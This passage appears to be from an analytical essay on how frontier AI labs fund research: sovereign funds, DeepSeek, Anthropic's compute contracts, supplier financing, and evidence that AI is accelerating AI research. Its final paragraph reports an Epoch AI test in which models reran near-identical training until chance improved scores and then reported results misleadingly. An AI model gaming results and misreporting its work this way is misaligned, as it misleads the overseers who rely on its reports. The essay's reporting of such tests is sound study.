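A new laboratory may not need to match them. It can skip experiments whose results others have published, and cheaper training methods reduce the cost of reaching any given level. SSI is pursuing what it calls a new research direction, which might need less compute than the usual approach, but it still seems to need a lot. SSI posted, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling," and is now buying a much larger computer. If it spent all of Nvidia's $5 billion on compute in a year, it would spend less than 40% of what Anthropic spends on research compute at its early 2026 rate.

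Thinking Machines has even larger plans. Nvidia announced an agreement with the lab to install at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, starting in early 2027. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and used about half of it for research, so one gigawatt would give Thinking Machines roughly as much computing power as OpenAI used for research that year.

Thinking Machines can't pay for a gigawatt of computing capacity out of its funding round. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion. If another company built one and recovered $55 billion in rent over five years, the rent would be $11 billion a year, before electricity and the owner's profit. All the money Thinking Machines has raised or hopes to raise, apart from Nvidia's undisclosed investment, would cover about nine months of that rent. To use the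 full gigawatt for longer, it would need customers or much larger investments.

Anthropic began in the same way, with $124 million and no product. It now spends over a hundred times that amount on research compute each year. No company has yet made such a jump without sales. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies with AI as their main business known to have raised more than $100 billion, and each was selling AI at a rate of at least $20 billion a year when it passed that mark. Two companies are a small sample, and both also had some of the best models, which attract investors as well as customers. Investors might also give a laboratory without revenue $100 billion if it asked, but Thinking Machines couldn't raise $5 billion on its first attempt.

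Smaller amounts can still pay for useful models. In July 2026 Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. Press accounts called it the strongest open-weight model from outside China, though it was behind the best Chinese ones. Inkling drew on the architecture of DeepSeek's V3 and was trained partly on text from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Thinking Machines did not have to pay for the research behind either model.

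In November the company released Inkling 2 Mini, a small model that rivals much larger ones on tests of software engineering and tool use. Investors had paid for progress on the skills that coding agents need, at a company that earned little from selling them. This is good evidence that development of autonomous AI would continue without coding revenue. But it doesn't show that the most capable systems would arrive on schedule, since Inkling was behind the frontier and built partly on other developers' work.

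### Do sovereign funds invest for returns?

Sovereign wealth funds have far more money than these laboratories' other backers, and a government might want AI for reasons unrelated to profit. If a state funded frontier research to increase its national power, a fall in coding sales would not necessarily reduce its investment.

GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, doesn't seem to be such an investor. It took part in Anthropic's September 2025 round and led the February 2026 round with Coatue, a private American investment firm. Both times it bought after sales had surged, alongside private investors who wanted a profit and could see the same sales figures. Singapore may also value its connection to a leading developer, but that motive isn't needed to explain the investment.

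The Qatar Investment Authority took part in the same two rounds, so its investments in Anthropic also came after sales had taken off. It and Abu Dhabi's MGX had bought shares in xAI at a much earlier stage of that company's development, in December 2024, when xAI earned very little from AI. The American venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz also invested in that round, so both states and private investors have been willing to invest before there are sales.

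MGX has the strongest strategic motive of the three. Abu Dhabi set it up in 2024 to invest in AI, and its chairman is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. In January 2025 MGX became one of the first four funders of Stargate, a project to build data centers for OpenAI in the United States. Four months later, OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt Stargate site in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati AI company that helped found MGX, would build it. That month, Reuters reported that the American government had reached a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year.

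The timing suggests that Abu Dhabi's investments in American AI helped it get chips and data centers, though nothing public shows that the investments were a condition of getting them. MGX has bought shares in three competitors, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. It might have done this to spread its financial risk, or to keep Abu Dhabi from depending on one supplier of AI.

Even a strategic investor may care about customers. A data center in Abu Dhabi earns rent from developers, who would need much less computing power if businesses stopped buying coding agents. Qatar is in a similar position. In December 2025 its AI company, Qai, and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield announced a $20 billion venture to build AI infrastructure in Qatar and abroad. The money pays for buildings and chips, which bring in revenue only if someone rents them. A government could use the chips itself, but few governments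 have enough work to keep a gigawatt of them busy.

OpenAI's autumn fundraising suggests that states consider price when they fund frontier research. The Financial Times named Abu Dhabi's MGX among the expected investors, yet OpenAI was still $9 billion short in early December. Abu Dhabi's funds manage well over $1 trillion, and it could have filled the gap within days if it had wanted frontier research at any price. The evidence is weak because OpenAI already had plenty of cash and its research was in no danger. Abu Dhabi might act differently if a developer it relied on were about to cut its research.

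Before Anthropic's coding sales had grown so large, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told employees that Middle Eastern investors could supply an estimated $100 billion or more. In the message, which Wired reported in July 2025, he expected that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without their money, though he was unhappy that authoritarian governments would profit. Anthropic was burning cash at the time but had stopped a year later. Revenue from customers had replaced part of what Amodei had hoped to get from the Gulf, making Anthropic less dependent on states.

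States would find it harder to replace customers. Suppose a fund with $500 billion, about the size of Qatar's, put 5% of its assets into one developer, an unusually large investment in a single company. The $25 billion would cover Anthropic's operating expenses for a little over four months at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Several funds together could keep a developer going for a year or two, perhaps long enough for customers to return. To replace the revenue permanently, they would have to make a similar investment every few months.

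Governments also invest for reasons largely unrelated to revenue or computing power. Albania, where Thinking Machines co-founder Mira Murati was born, had to amend its 2025 budget to put $10 million into the company's first round. That was half a percent of the round, so the company could easily have done without it.

### DeepSeek: a hedge fund's research project

DeepSeek is the best-known developer that started without customers or outside investors. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had co-founded High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI to choose its trades. High-Flyer bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the United States restricted their export to China in 2022. Liang set up DeepSeek in 2023, and High-Flyer paid for its early work.

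Liang told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2023 that venture capital firms were reluctant to fund pure research because they needed a way to sell their shares and wanted products soon. High-Flyer made no such demands. In another interview a year later, he said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. On this account, the company was limited by hardware that China couldn't legally buy, so more revenue would have helped little.

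The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report, published in December 2024, put the cost of the model's final training run at $5.6 million, assuming that DeepSeek rented its chips for $2 an hour each. Many people have taken DeepSeek as proof that frontier AI is cheap, but the report explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments, which make up most of a developer's research compute. A month later, SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated that DeepSeek's and High-Flyer's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. Other analysts have disputed that estimate, but even a third of it would be about a hundred times the cost of the final run.

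High-Flyer could afford to spend on that scale for a while. It managed about $10 billion at the end of 2025, after its funds returned an average of 57% that year. If no clients had added or withdrawn money, the funds would have gained about $3.6 billion. A typical hedge fund keeps 20% of its gains, which would be roughly $700 million. Anthropic spent almost six times that amount on research compute in 2025, and by early 2026 its annual rate of spending was over 18 times that amount. High-Flyer also had savings from earlier years, but it would have needed many more years like 2025 to keep up with Anthropic's spending.

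Even so, DeepSeek's models have stayed fairly close to the frontier. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In its paper on V3.2, a model it released in December 2025, DeepSeek wrote that the model knew less about the world than the leading proprietary models because it was trained with less compute, and that the company planned to use more.

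Seven months is a short lag for a company with so much less money. If customers stopped paying for coding agents and the American leaders halted their research, developers like DeepSeek could probably catch up to the leaders' last models within about a year. They might not be able to go further at the same speed, because following is cheaper than leading. A follower knows which ideas have worked and can train its models on the leaders' output.

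In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with Claude and training their own models on them. By Anthropic's account, DeepSeek was responsible for only about 150,000 of these exchanges, so copying Claude can't explain much of its success. DeepSeek has also produced methods that others use, including Thinking Machines, which used them for Inkling. Still, followers benefit from research that customers of American developers help pay for, and if that research slowed, the followers' own research would probably slow too.

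DeepSeek is therefore strong evidence that a rich owner can pay for capable models without selling coding agents, but much weaker evidence that such an owner could pay for the most capable ones. DeepSeek publishes no accounts, so outsiders can't tell how its budget has grown since those early years or how much its customers now contribute.

### What the Chinese listings revealed

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, and MiniMax published their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Neither had nearly enough sales to fund its research. MiniMax's revenue covered 17% of its expenses in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai's covered 9% in the first half of that year.

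Most of that revenue came from sources other than coding agents. MiniMax earned about 71% of its revenue from its own apps, such as Talkie, in which people chat with fictional characters, and Hailuo, which generates video. Z.ai earned about 85% of its revenue from installing its models on customers' own computers, mostly for Chinese businesses and public bodies. Both companies have since promoted their models for programming, but they had trained strong models before revenue from coding could have paid for them.

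In March 2025, investment companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million) into Z.ai. At the rate Z.ai was spending in the first half of that year, this would pay for about eight months of research compute, so public money at this scale can replace customer revenue for a while. Chinese cities compete to attract technology companies, which gave these three a reason to invest even if the shares never made a profit.

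Z.ai then raised about $558 million from stock market investors in its offering, and MiniMax raised about $619 million. If their losses had continued at the 2025 rate, the money would have lasted Z.ai about a year and MiniMax nearly two. Each company was worth about $6.5 billion at the offering price, roughly 120 times annualized revenue for Z.ai and 90 times for MiniMax. These multiples are higher than Anthropic's and OpenAI's when they raised money in March 2025, so buyers were paying for future growth. They may have looked at Anthropic's sales to judge how large the market could become.

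Investors can ignore sales much more easily when a company is small. Z.ai and MiniMax together earned about $125 million a year from customers, which a single city or venture capital firm could replace. If coding makes up half of Anthropic's revenue, replacing that half would take about $34 billion a year, more than 270 times as much.

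## Long-term contracts for computing power, and suppliers who invest in their customers

The largest developers have promised to spend far more on computing power than small laboratories, cities or sovereign funds have ever supplied. By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases running to 2045, most of it for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Its customers have promised it very little revenue. Some suppliers help close that gap by investing in the developers that buy from them, but part of that investment also depends on sales.

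### How a take-or-pay contract works

Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for reserved capacity even if the capacity goes unused. If a developer agrees to spend at least $10 billion a year with a cloud company but uses only $7 billion worth of computing, it still owes the other $3 billion, a payment known as a true-up.

Suppliers want this promise because they pay for a data center long before it earns anything. Suppose a one-gigawatt center costs $55 billion, and its owner borrows $44 billion at 8% interest, repayable in equal installments over five years. The owner owes its lenders $11 billion a year. If the tenant left after one year, the owner would still have $36.5 billion of debt, and its chips would be a year older and worth less. The lenders therefore want a tenant that is bound by contract to stay.

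Lenders also want evidence that the tenant will have the money. Zinner (2026) points out in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that a minimum commitment gives a supplier the right to payment but doesn't guarantee that Anthropic will be able to pay. Lenders therefore rely partly on the developer's future revenue, even when the borrower is another company.

*Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that at the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Other companies own the buildings and equipment, which they can finance because Anthropic has promised to pay rent. Some of the power and data center contracts last 20 years, while the chip leases last five. A lender can resell chips, but a gas plant built for one tenant is worth much less without that tenant.

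Several layers of lenders can finance a single lease. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a deal of about $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging. A company set up for the purpose would borrow the money, buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, would protect the safest group of lenders if the chips lost more value than expected. In August Broadcom was also in talks to raise more than $60 billion of debt to finance chips for Anthropic and others (Dina (2026), in *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips*).

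### What Anthropic has promised each supplier

The table lists Anthropic's commitments to its five main suppliers. The figures for the three cloud companies come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), the SpaceX terms from Zinner, and the Broadcom rent from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

| Supplier | Amount, $ billions | Period | Can Anthropic leave early? |
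| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | at least 121.3 | April 2026–July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | at least 110.0 | May 2026–April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least 44.9 | November 2026–June 2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft doesn't deliver |
| SpaceX | up to 120.5 | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
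| Broadcom | 125.2 | Five years | Not disclosed |

Sean calculates that the minimums in the three cloud contracts come to about $34 billion a year if spread evenly over each contract. That is half of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The money becomes due only as the suppliers deliver capacity, so a late data center also delays payment. The minimum in the Microsoft contract had risen to $47.2 billion by the final prospectus.

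Anthropic's largest monthly payment, to SpaceX, will be the easiest to cancel. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which it expected to happen in December 2026. That is $37 billion a year, more than its average annual minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. But the periods in which neither side can cancel end in January and March 2027.

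Broadcom offers Anthropic credit rather than a way out of the contract. Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of the rent, or about a third, with notes, which are promises to pay later. The notes carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). At that rate, a dollar of postponed rent grows to $1.56 in five years. The notes would help Anthropic through a temporary fall in sales but make a permanent one more expensive.

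### Why the published totals differ

Reporters who read the same prospectus arrived at very different totals for Anthropic's commitments, mainly because they counted different contracts.

| Count | Total, $ billions | What it includes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kahn, lower figure | at least 475 | Cloud contracts |
| Forlini | 542–567 | $417 billion of contracts, plus chips for 2028–2031 |
| Tully | 630 | Seven contracts for cloud services and equipment leases |
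| Kahn, higher figure | up to 750 | Cloud contracts and chip leases |
| Mowshowitz | roughly 800 | All compute commitments |
| Anthropic, November 2 | 895.4 | Purchase and lease obligations |
| Anthropic, November 10 | 900.9 | The same, updated |

Kahn's lower figure includes $389.9 billion for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. That is exactly the sum of the minimum payments to the three cloud companies in the first version of the prospectus and the full $120.5 billion for SpaceX. The figure therefore combines payments that Anthropic can't avoid with a maximum it may never reach. The rest of Kahn's figure covers smaller cloud companies such as Nscale and Lambda.

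The higher figure of $750 billion appears to add Broadcom's $125.2 billion lease and Anthropic's plan to buy more of Google's chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. Adding the lease and the top of that estimate to $475 billion gives about $750 billion. Without the future chips, the total is about $600 billion, so Tully's $630 billion probably covers mostly the same contracts.

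Forlini's total also includes the future chips but seems to leave out some of the leases. She dates the other $417 billion to the end of 2025, but Global Data Center Hub reports only $54.6 billion in purchase commitments and $50.2 billion in leases that had not started at that date, so most of the contracts in the $417 billion were probably signed in 2026.

The same publication's figures suggest how Mowshowitz could have reached $800 billion. In June, Anthropic had $265.6 billion of purchase commitments on top of the $321.4 billion of leases. It later signed or amended agreements worth another $245 billion. These add up to $832 billion, but the categories overlap, so the true total was somewhat lower.

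Anthropic left its own total blank in October. The totals it published in November are the most complete, but they exclude the chips for 2028 to 2031, which would bring the commitments to more than $1 trillion.

### Fixed costs and customers who can leave

Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of Tully's $630 billion, or $441 billion. At the end of June, it had $10.8 billion of contracted future sales, so it had about $41 in non-cancellable commitments to suppliers for every dollar of those sales. Contracted sales had grown to $13.8 billion by September, but even if all of that came in within a year, it would cover only a fifth of the compute and other commitments due in that year.

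This comparison makes Anthropic's position look worse than it is. A supermarket signs a ten-year lease without any promise that shoppers will come back, and most supermarkets can pay their rent. Whether a company can meet such a commitment depends on how many customers stay. Anthropic's customers had been spending more every quarter, but most of its revenue was less than a year old, while a supermarket may have decades of steady trade behind it.

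EconoTimes reports that $451.6 billion of Anthropic's payments fall due before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion would nearly cover the first year's payments. The remaining payments average about $117 billion a year. To cover them from sales, Anthropic would need about 45% more revenue than its October run rate, and more still to pay its staff.

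Anthropic acknowledged this in its prospectus. To meet the commitments, it wrote, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" (quoted in Kahn).

### OpenAI's $600 billion, $750 billion and $856 billion

The three totals reported for OpenAI are spending plans, not signed contracts. In February 2026 the company told investors that it would spend around $600 billion on compute by 2030. In July it raised the projection to $750 billion, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). Stan describes a presentation from the same month that put the total at $856 billion for 2026 to 2030.

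The increase from $600 billion in February to $750 billion in July was probably a change of plan, since the figures are five months apart, although Stan warns that different definitions could explain part of it. The $750 billion and $856 billion figures both date from July and more likely differ in scope, because the larger one covers infrastructure as well as computing power.

OpenAI's signed contracts total $730.4 billion, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). This tracker counts contracts at face value and includes maximum amounts. Oracle has about $300 billion of the total and Microsoft $250 billion. Amazon has $248 billion in contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic, of which OpenAI's share is about $138 billion. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell how much it would owe if its customers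 left.

The July presentation shows how much OpenAI expects from customers. It projected total cash burn of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, less than a third of the planned $856 billion. Customers would have to supply most of the other $578 billion and also pay for staff. Stan notes that partners are financing much of the construction, which reduces what OpenAI must pay at first. But those partners will expect rent, so their financing mostly postpones the need for customer revenue.

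### How money moves between Amazon and Anthropic

Supplier financing can be circular, meaning that a supplier invests in a developer that then buys from it. Amazon's dealings with Anthropic are an example.

1. Amazon supplies capital. In April 2026 it bought about $5 billion of Anthropic's shares. It also held $6.2 billion of older convertible notes, and it promised up to $15 billion more as Anthropic reached milestones for computing capacity.
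2. Anthropic agrees to buy computing. That same month it committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years.
3. Amazon reports the business. The promised spending enters its backlog of future sales, and becomes revenue as Amazon delivers the computing. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum equals about 19% of the $578 billion backlog that Amazon's cloud division reported in September.
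4. Amazon's investment gains value. At the price of Anthropic's November offering, the shares promised to holders of those $6.2 billion of notes were worth $152.8 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors.
5. Amazon can invest again. A large backlog and a valuable stake should make it easier to sell shares or borrow, though no public record connects a particular Amazon bond or share sale to Anthropic.

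Amazon's investment can pay for at most about 24% of the $110 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend. Amazon's $5 billion purchase, the outstanding notes and the promised $15 billion add up to about $26 billion, some of which Anthropic has already spent. Anthropic has to find the rest of the $110 billion elsewhere.

In July, AMD made a similar pledge to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which buys its chips. Weeks later, AMD raised $4.75 billion in its largest dollar bond sale (Stanciuc (2026), in *AMD raises $4.75bn in its biggest ever bond sale*). The timing suggests a connection between the pledge and the bond sale, but AMD also had other uses for the cash.

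### Does supplier money disguise weak demand?

Critics argue that circular deals make demand look stronger than it is. If a chip maker gives a developer $10 billion and the developer spends it on chips, the chip maker reports $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has paid. Equipment makers such as Lucent made similar deals in the late 1990s. They lent new telephone companies money to buy the lenders' equipment, and lost much of it when those companies failed.

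In the largest proposed deal of this kind, Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, but early in 2026 it agreed to buy $30 billion of shares instead, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). Amazon promised OpenAI another $50 billion in the same round. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced both investments, along with agreements to obtain computing power from the two companies.

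The usual reply is that businesses and consumers now pay real money for AI. That reply was weak for Anthropic in early 2025, when it spent about twice its revenue on compute, but strong by late 2026. Its five largest customers accounted for 21% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Even if all five were also suppliers and none of their spending reflected real demand, the other customers still paid $13.4 billion, well over the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure.

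Some money still flows back and forth between Anthropic and its suppliers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft buy Anthropic's models for their own use or products. Cursor pays for Claude and belongs to SpaceX, which rents data centers to Anthropic. Some other customers are young companies that pay for coding agents with investors' money, and they might stop if investors lost interest in AI. These payments reflect real use, but they may not last as long as payments from a bank or a retailer.

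OpenAI is more exposed to the criticism because its revenue covers less than half of its costs. Amazon and Nvidia together promised $80 billion of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in early 2026. Nvidia later agreed to support the first phase of a data center project in Ohio with as much as $105 billion (Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026)). The project could eventually supply OpenAI with 8 gigawatts, but the first 0.8 gigawatts will arrive only by 2028. Much of OpenAI's demand for computing power therefore depends on revenue it expects to earn years later.

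### The suppliers' $26 billion share purchase

Seven suppliers bought $26 billion of shares alongside Anthropic's public offering in November. Google and Nvidia paid $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft $1 billion each, and the chip manufacturer TSMC $500 million. Together they supplied enough to cover more than a third of the $70.7 billion that Anthropic owes under its commitments in the first year.

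The purchase is weak evidence that suppliers were hiding a lack of demand, even though it looks circular. The suppliers paid the same $83 a share as the public, whose orders had pushed the price above the expected range, and Anthropic could have completed the public offering without them. Their promise to buy may have reassured other investors, but public buyers supplied more than three times as much money.

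Some of the seven invested in Anthropic in November under earlier arrangements. Google was using an option from a previous financing agreement, and AMD was fulfilling part of its July pledge. Cape Fear Advisors suggests that Nvidia was also carrying out an earlier agreement, though Nvidia has not confirmed this. Excluding money from these arrangements, the suppliers invested only $3.5 billion.

It is harder to say whether suppliers would replace lost coding revenue. They have a strong reason to keep a large customer in business, since its failure would leave them with empty data centers. Google can provide further financing until 2030, but it may defer part of it if Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months falls below agreed targets. The agreement originally allowed up to $20 billion, but Google's November purchase may have reduced that to $10 billion. Amazon's remaining $15 billion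 depends on computing capacity, so Anthropic could receive it even if sales fell, as long as it kept expanding.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic. If it ran short of money, they could take back some of the capacity for their own models instead of lending it more. Business partners mostly hold shares without votes, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so the three companies' influence over Anthropic's choices comes mainly from the contracts.

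### Amodei on how much compute to buy

In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying more compute if it expected extremely capable AI so soon. Amodei replied that he was fairly sure about the technology but not about the revenue. He thought AI systems might match a country of geniuses within one or two years, but that the trillions of dollars in sales could come a year or two after that, or perhaps five years later. A developer has to reserve data centers one or two years ahead, before it knows when that revenue will arrive.

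Amodei gave the example of Anthropic, whose annualized revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold each year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, so Anthropic could order $1 trillion a year of compute to match. But if revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt".

The table extends his example to three sizes of compute bill. It shows one year's revenue minus the compute bill, ignoring all other costs. Revenue would be $250 billion if it grew fivefold each year instead of tenfold, and $100 billion if the tenfold growth came a year late.

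| Yearly compute bill, $ billions | Revenue of 1,000 | Revenue of 250 | Revenue of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0 | −750 | −900 |
| 300 | 700 | −50 | −200 |
| 100 | 900 | 150 | 0 |

A developer that orders too little computing power has to turn customers away, but it survives. If it orders $1 trillion a year, it could lose more in one year than any AI company has ever raised, with years left on its contracts. Amodei therefore preferred to buy enough for hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue, not trillions. In December 2025 he had said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth case near the 10th percentile, meaning he expected sales to exceed that case about nine times out of ten.

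Patel objected that a developer with such capable AI would not need to wait for customers, because it could put the AI to work on its own research. Amodei answered that research compute has diminishing returns. Raising research from 50% to 70% of a developer's compute would give researchers only 1.4 times as much to work with, and a rival that bought far more compute might go bankrupt before the extra research paid off. His answer is weaker if the AI could use the added compute to make much faster progress, since a developer might then reasonably accept more financial risk.

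Demand in 2026 was far above the cautious case. Anthropic's run rate reached about $80 billion by the end of October, roughly eight times its January level, and the company had to buy $5 billion of expensive short-term compute in the third quarter. Amodei says a developer makes a profit when it underestimates demand, because customers use chips that researchers would otherwise have had. If it overestimates demand, it makes a loss but has plenty of compute for research.

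Amodei also said that developers don't use all their compute for training because without revenue they "couldn't raise money" or arrange the next year's compute. SSI raised billions of dollars without sales, so his claim is too strong for a small laboratory. The claim is more plausible for a company that has to pay $70 billion in a year, but Amodei runs a company with high sales and has an interest in presenting them as essential.

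### Do commitments make revenue more necessary?

A developer that rents compute one year at a time can respond to weak sales by renting less, which slows both its research and its losses. If sales stay flat, it can usually do as much research next year as it did this year.

Long-term commitments remove much of that flexibility. If Anthropic's sales stayed at $80 billion a year while its committed payments rose to an average of $117 billion, it would fall $37 billion short each year before paying for anything else. The roughly $250 billion it had after its November share sale would cover that shortfall and its other costs, at their third-quarter level, until about 2031. The money would run out sooner if Anthropic also bought the chips planned for 2028 to 2031. Flat sales would not stop its research soon, but Anthropic now needs growth to carry out its plans.

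In the first months after a fall in sales, long-term contracts for computing power would probably protect research, because researchers could use the chips that customers no longer needed. A company without such contracts might lose that capacity to a rival.

Anthropic can also still change some of its plans. It can cancel the SpaceX contracts, and in its newer data centers it tries to secure the building first and commit to chips later. Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of a data center's cost, so delaying them could save a lot of money. But Anthropic has less flexibility under the Broadcom lease, where it has already promised $125.2 billion for chips.

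Commitments therefore reduce the need for revenue from month to month but increase it over several years. The effect on OpenAI is probably similar, but its strength is unknown because the company's cancellation terms are unpublished. Much of the revenue Anthropic needs comes from coding. If coding makes up half of its sales, the other half came to about $34 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. That would just cover the average minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, leaving nothing for Broadcom's rent or the researchers' salaries.

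## Developers' own use of coding agents as a reason to build them

A developer doesn't have to sell a coding agent to benefit from it. AI researchers spend much of their time writing code and running experiments, and an agent that can do such work for a bank can do it for them too. The argument that developers would build autonomous agents without outside buyers has three premises:

1. Coding agents already speed up AI research.
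2. Faster research is worth more to a developer than the sales it would give up.
3. Someone will pay the developer's costs until the research pays off.

The second premise rests mainly on the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does most of the work of building better AI. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out that the first company to automate its research stands to gain a decisive advantage.

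Anthropic has told investors that it aims to use Claude to build its successors. Mowshowitz identifies this aim, "closing the loop", as the core business plan in the prospectus, and adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. Research speed is therefore a strong motive, but partly a commercial one, since a company with little business to lose has less to fear from rivals.

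### How much faster research has become at Anthropic

In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026) wrote that AI had already automated a major part of AI research by May 2026. As a co-founder of Anthropic, he knows the work well but has an interest in the claim. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic for 11 weeks. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute and AI use. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

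The main public measure was AECI, an index Anthropic uses to track how well its models do on tasks with checkable answers. METR compared how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5–2.8 |
| Other ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1–2.9 |
| With all developers' models included | 1.4 |
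| METR's overall judgment | about 2 |

METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The lower result for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later gain. It could also mean that other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

A faster rise in scores doesn't show that AI caused it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) emphasizes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR thought that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, a model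 it announced in April 2026, fits that view, since a passage quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* attributes the gains the company could identify to human research.

Readers can't check METR's reasoning about causes because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Even so, METR probably didn't just find what it expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the speed-up is clear only when unreleased models are counted.

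Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its private ones. In August it told the public that AI had made research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is the threshold in its safety policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In an amended prospectus on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

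### What a doubling implies about researchers' work

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if progress doubled, AI must have made the researchers themselves much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Models improve because developers find better algorithms and use more training compute. Suppose algorithms contribute progress at rate a and compute at rate c. For total progress to double while c stays the same, progress from algorithms has to rise from a to 2a + c, which is 2 + c/a times its old rate. That is 2.5 times if compute used to contribute half as much as algorithms, and three times if it contributed equally. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.

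Finding better algorithms takes both labor, L, and compute for experiments, E. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

speed of finding better algorithms = √(L × E).

Without extra compute for experiments, researchers would need four to nine times as much effective labor to work two to three times as fast. Cotra raises the figure to perhaps 10 because researchers who work faster also run out of easy ideas sooner. Some Anthropic employees put the speed-up at 12 in informal polls, though METR gave those answers little weight.

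The estimate depends on several guesses, but if it is even roughly right, no developer could get the same help by hiring. Having that much labor wouldn't make chips less important to a developer. Experiments, which need chips, would be more likely to limit research, and the agents need chips too.

### Epoch AI's test of automated research

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models could complete a research project alone, rather than just speed up researchers. Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a training method. It compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had internet access or had seen the paper that introduced that method.

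Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count, but 15% after accounting for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 produced no useful improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, then reported their results misleadingly.

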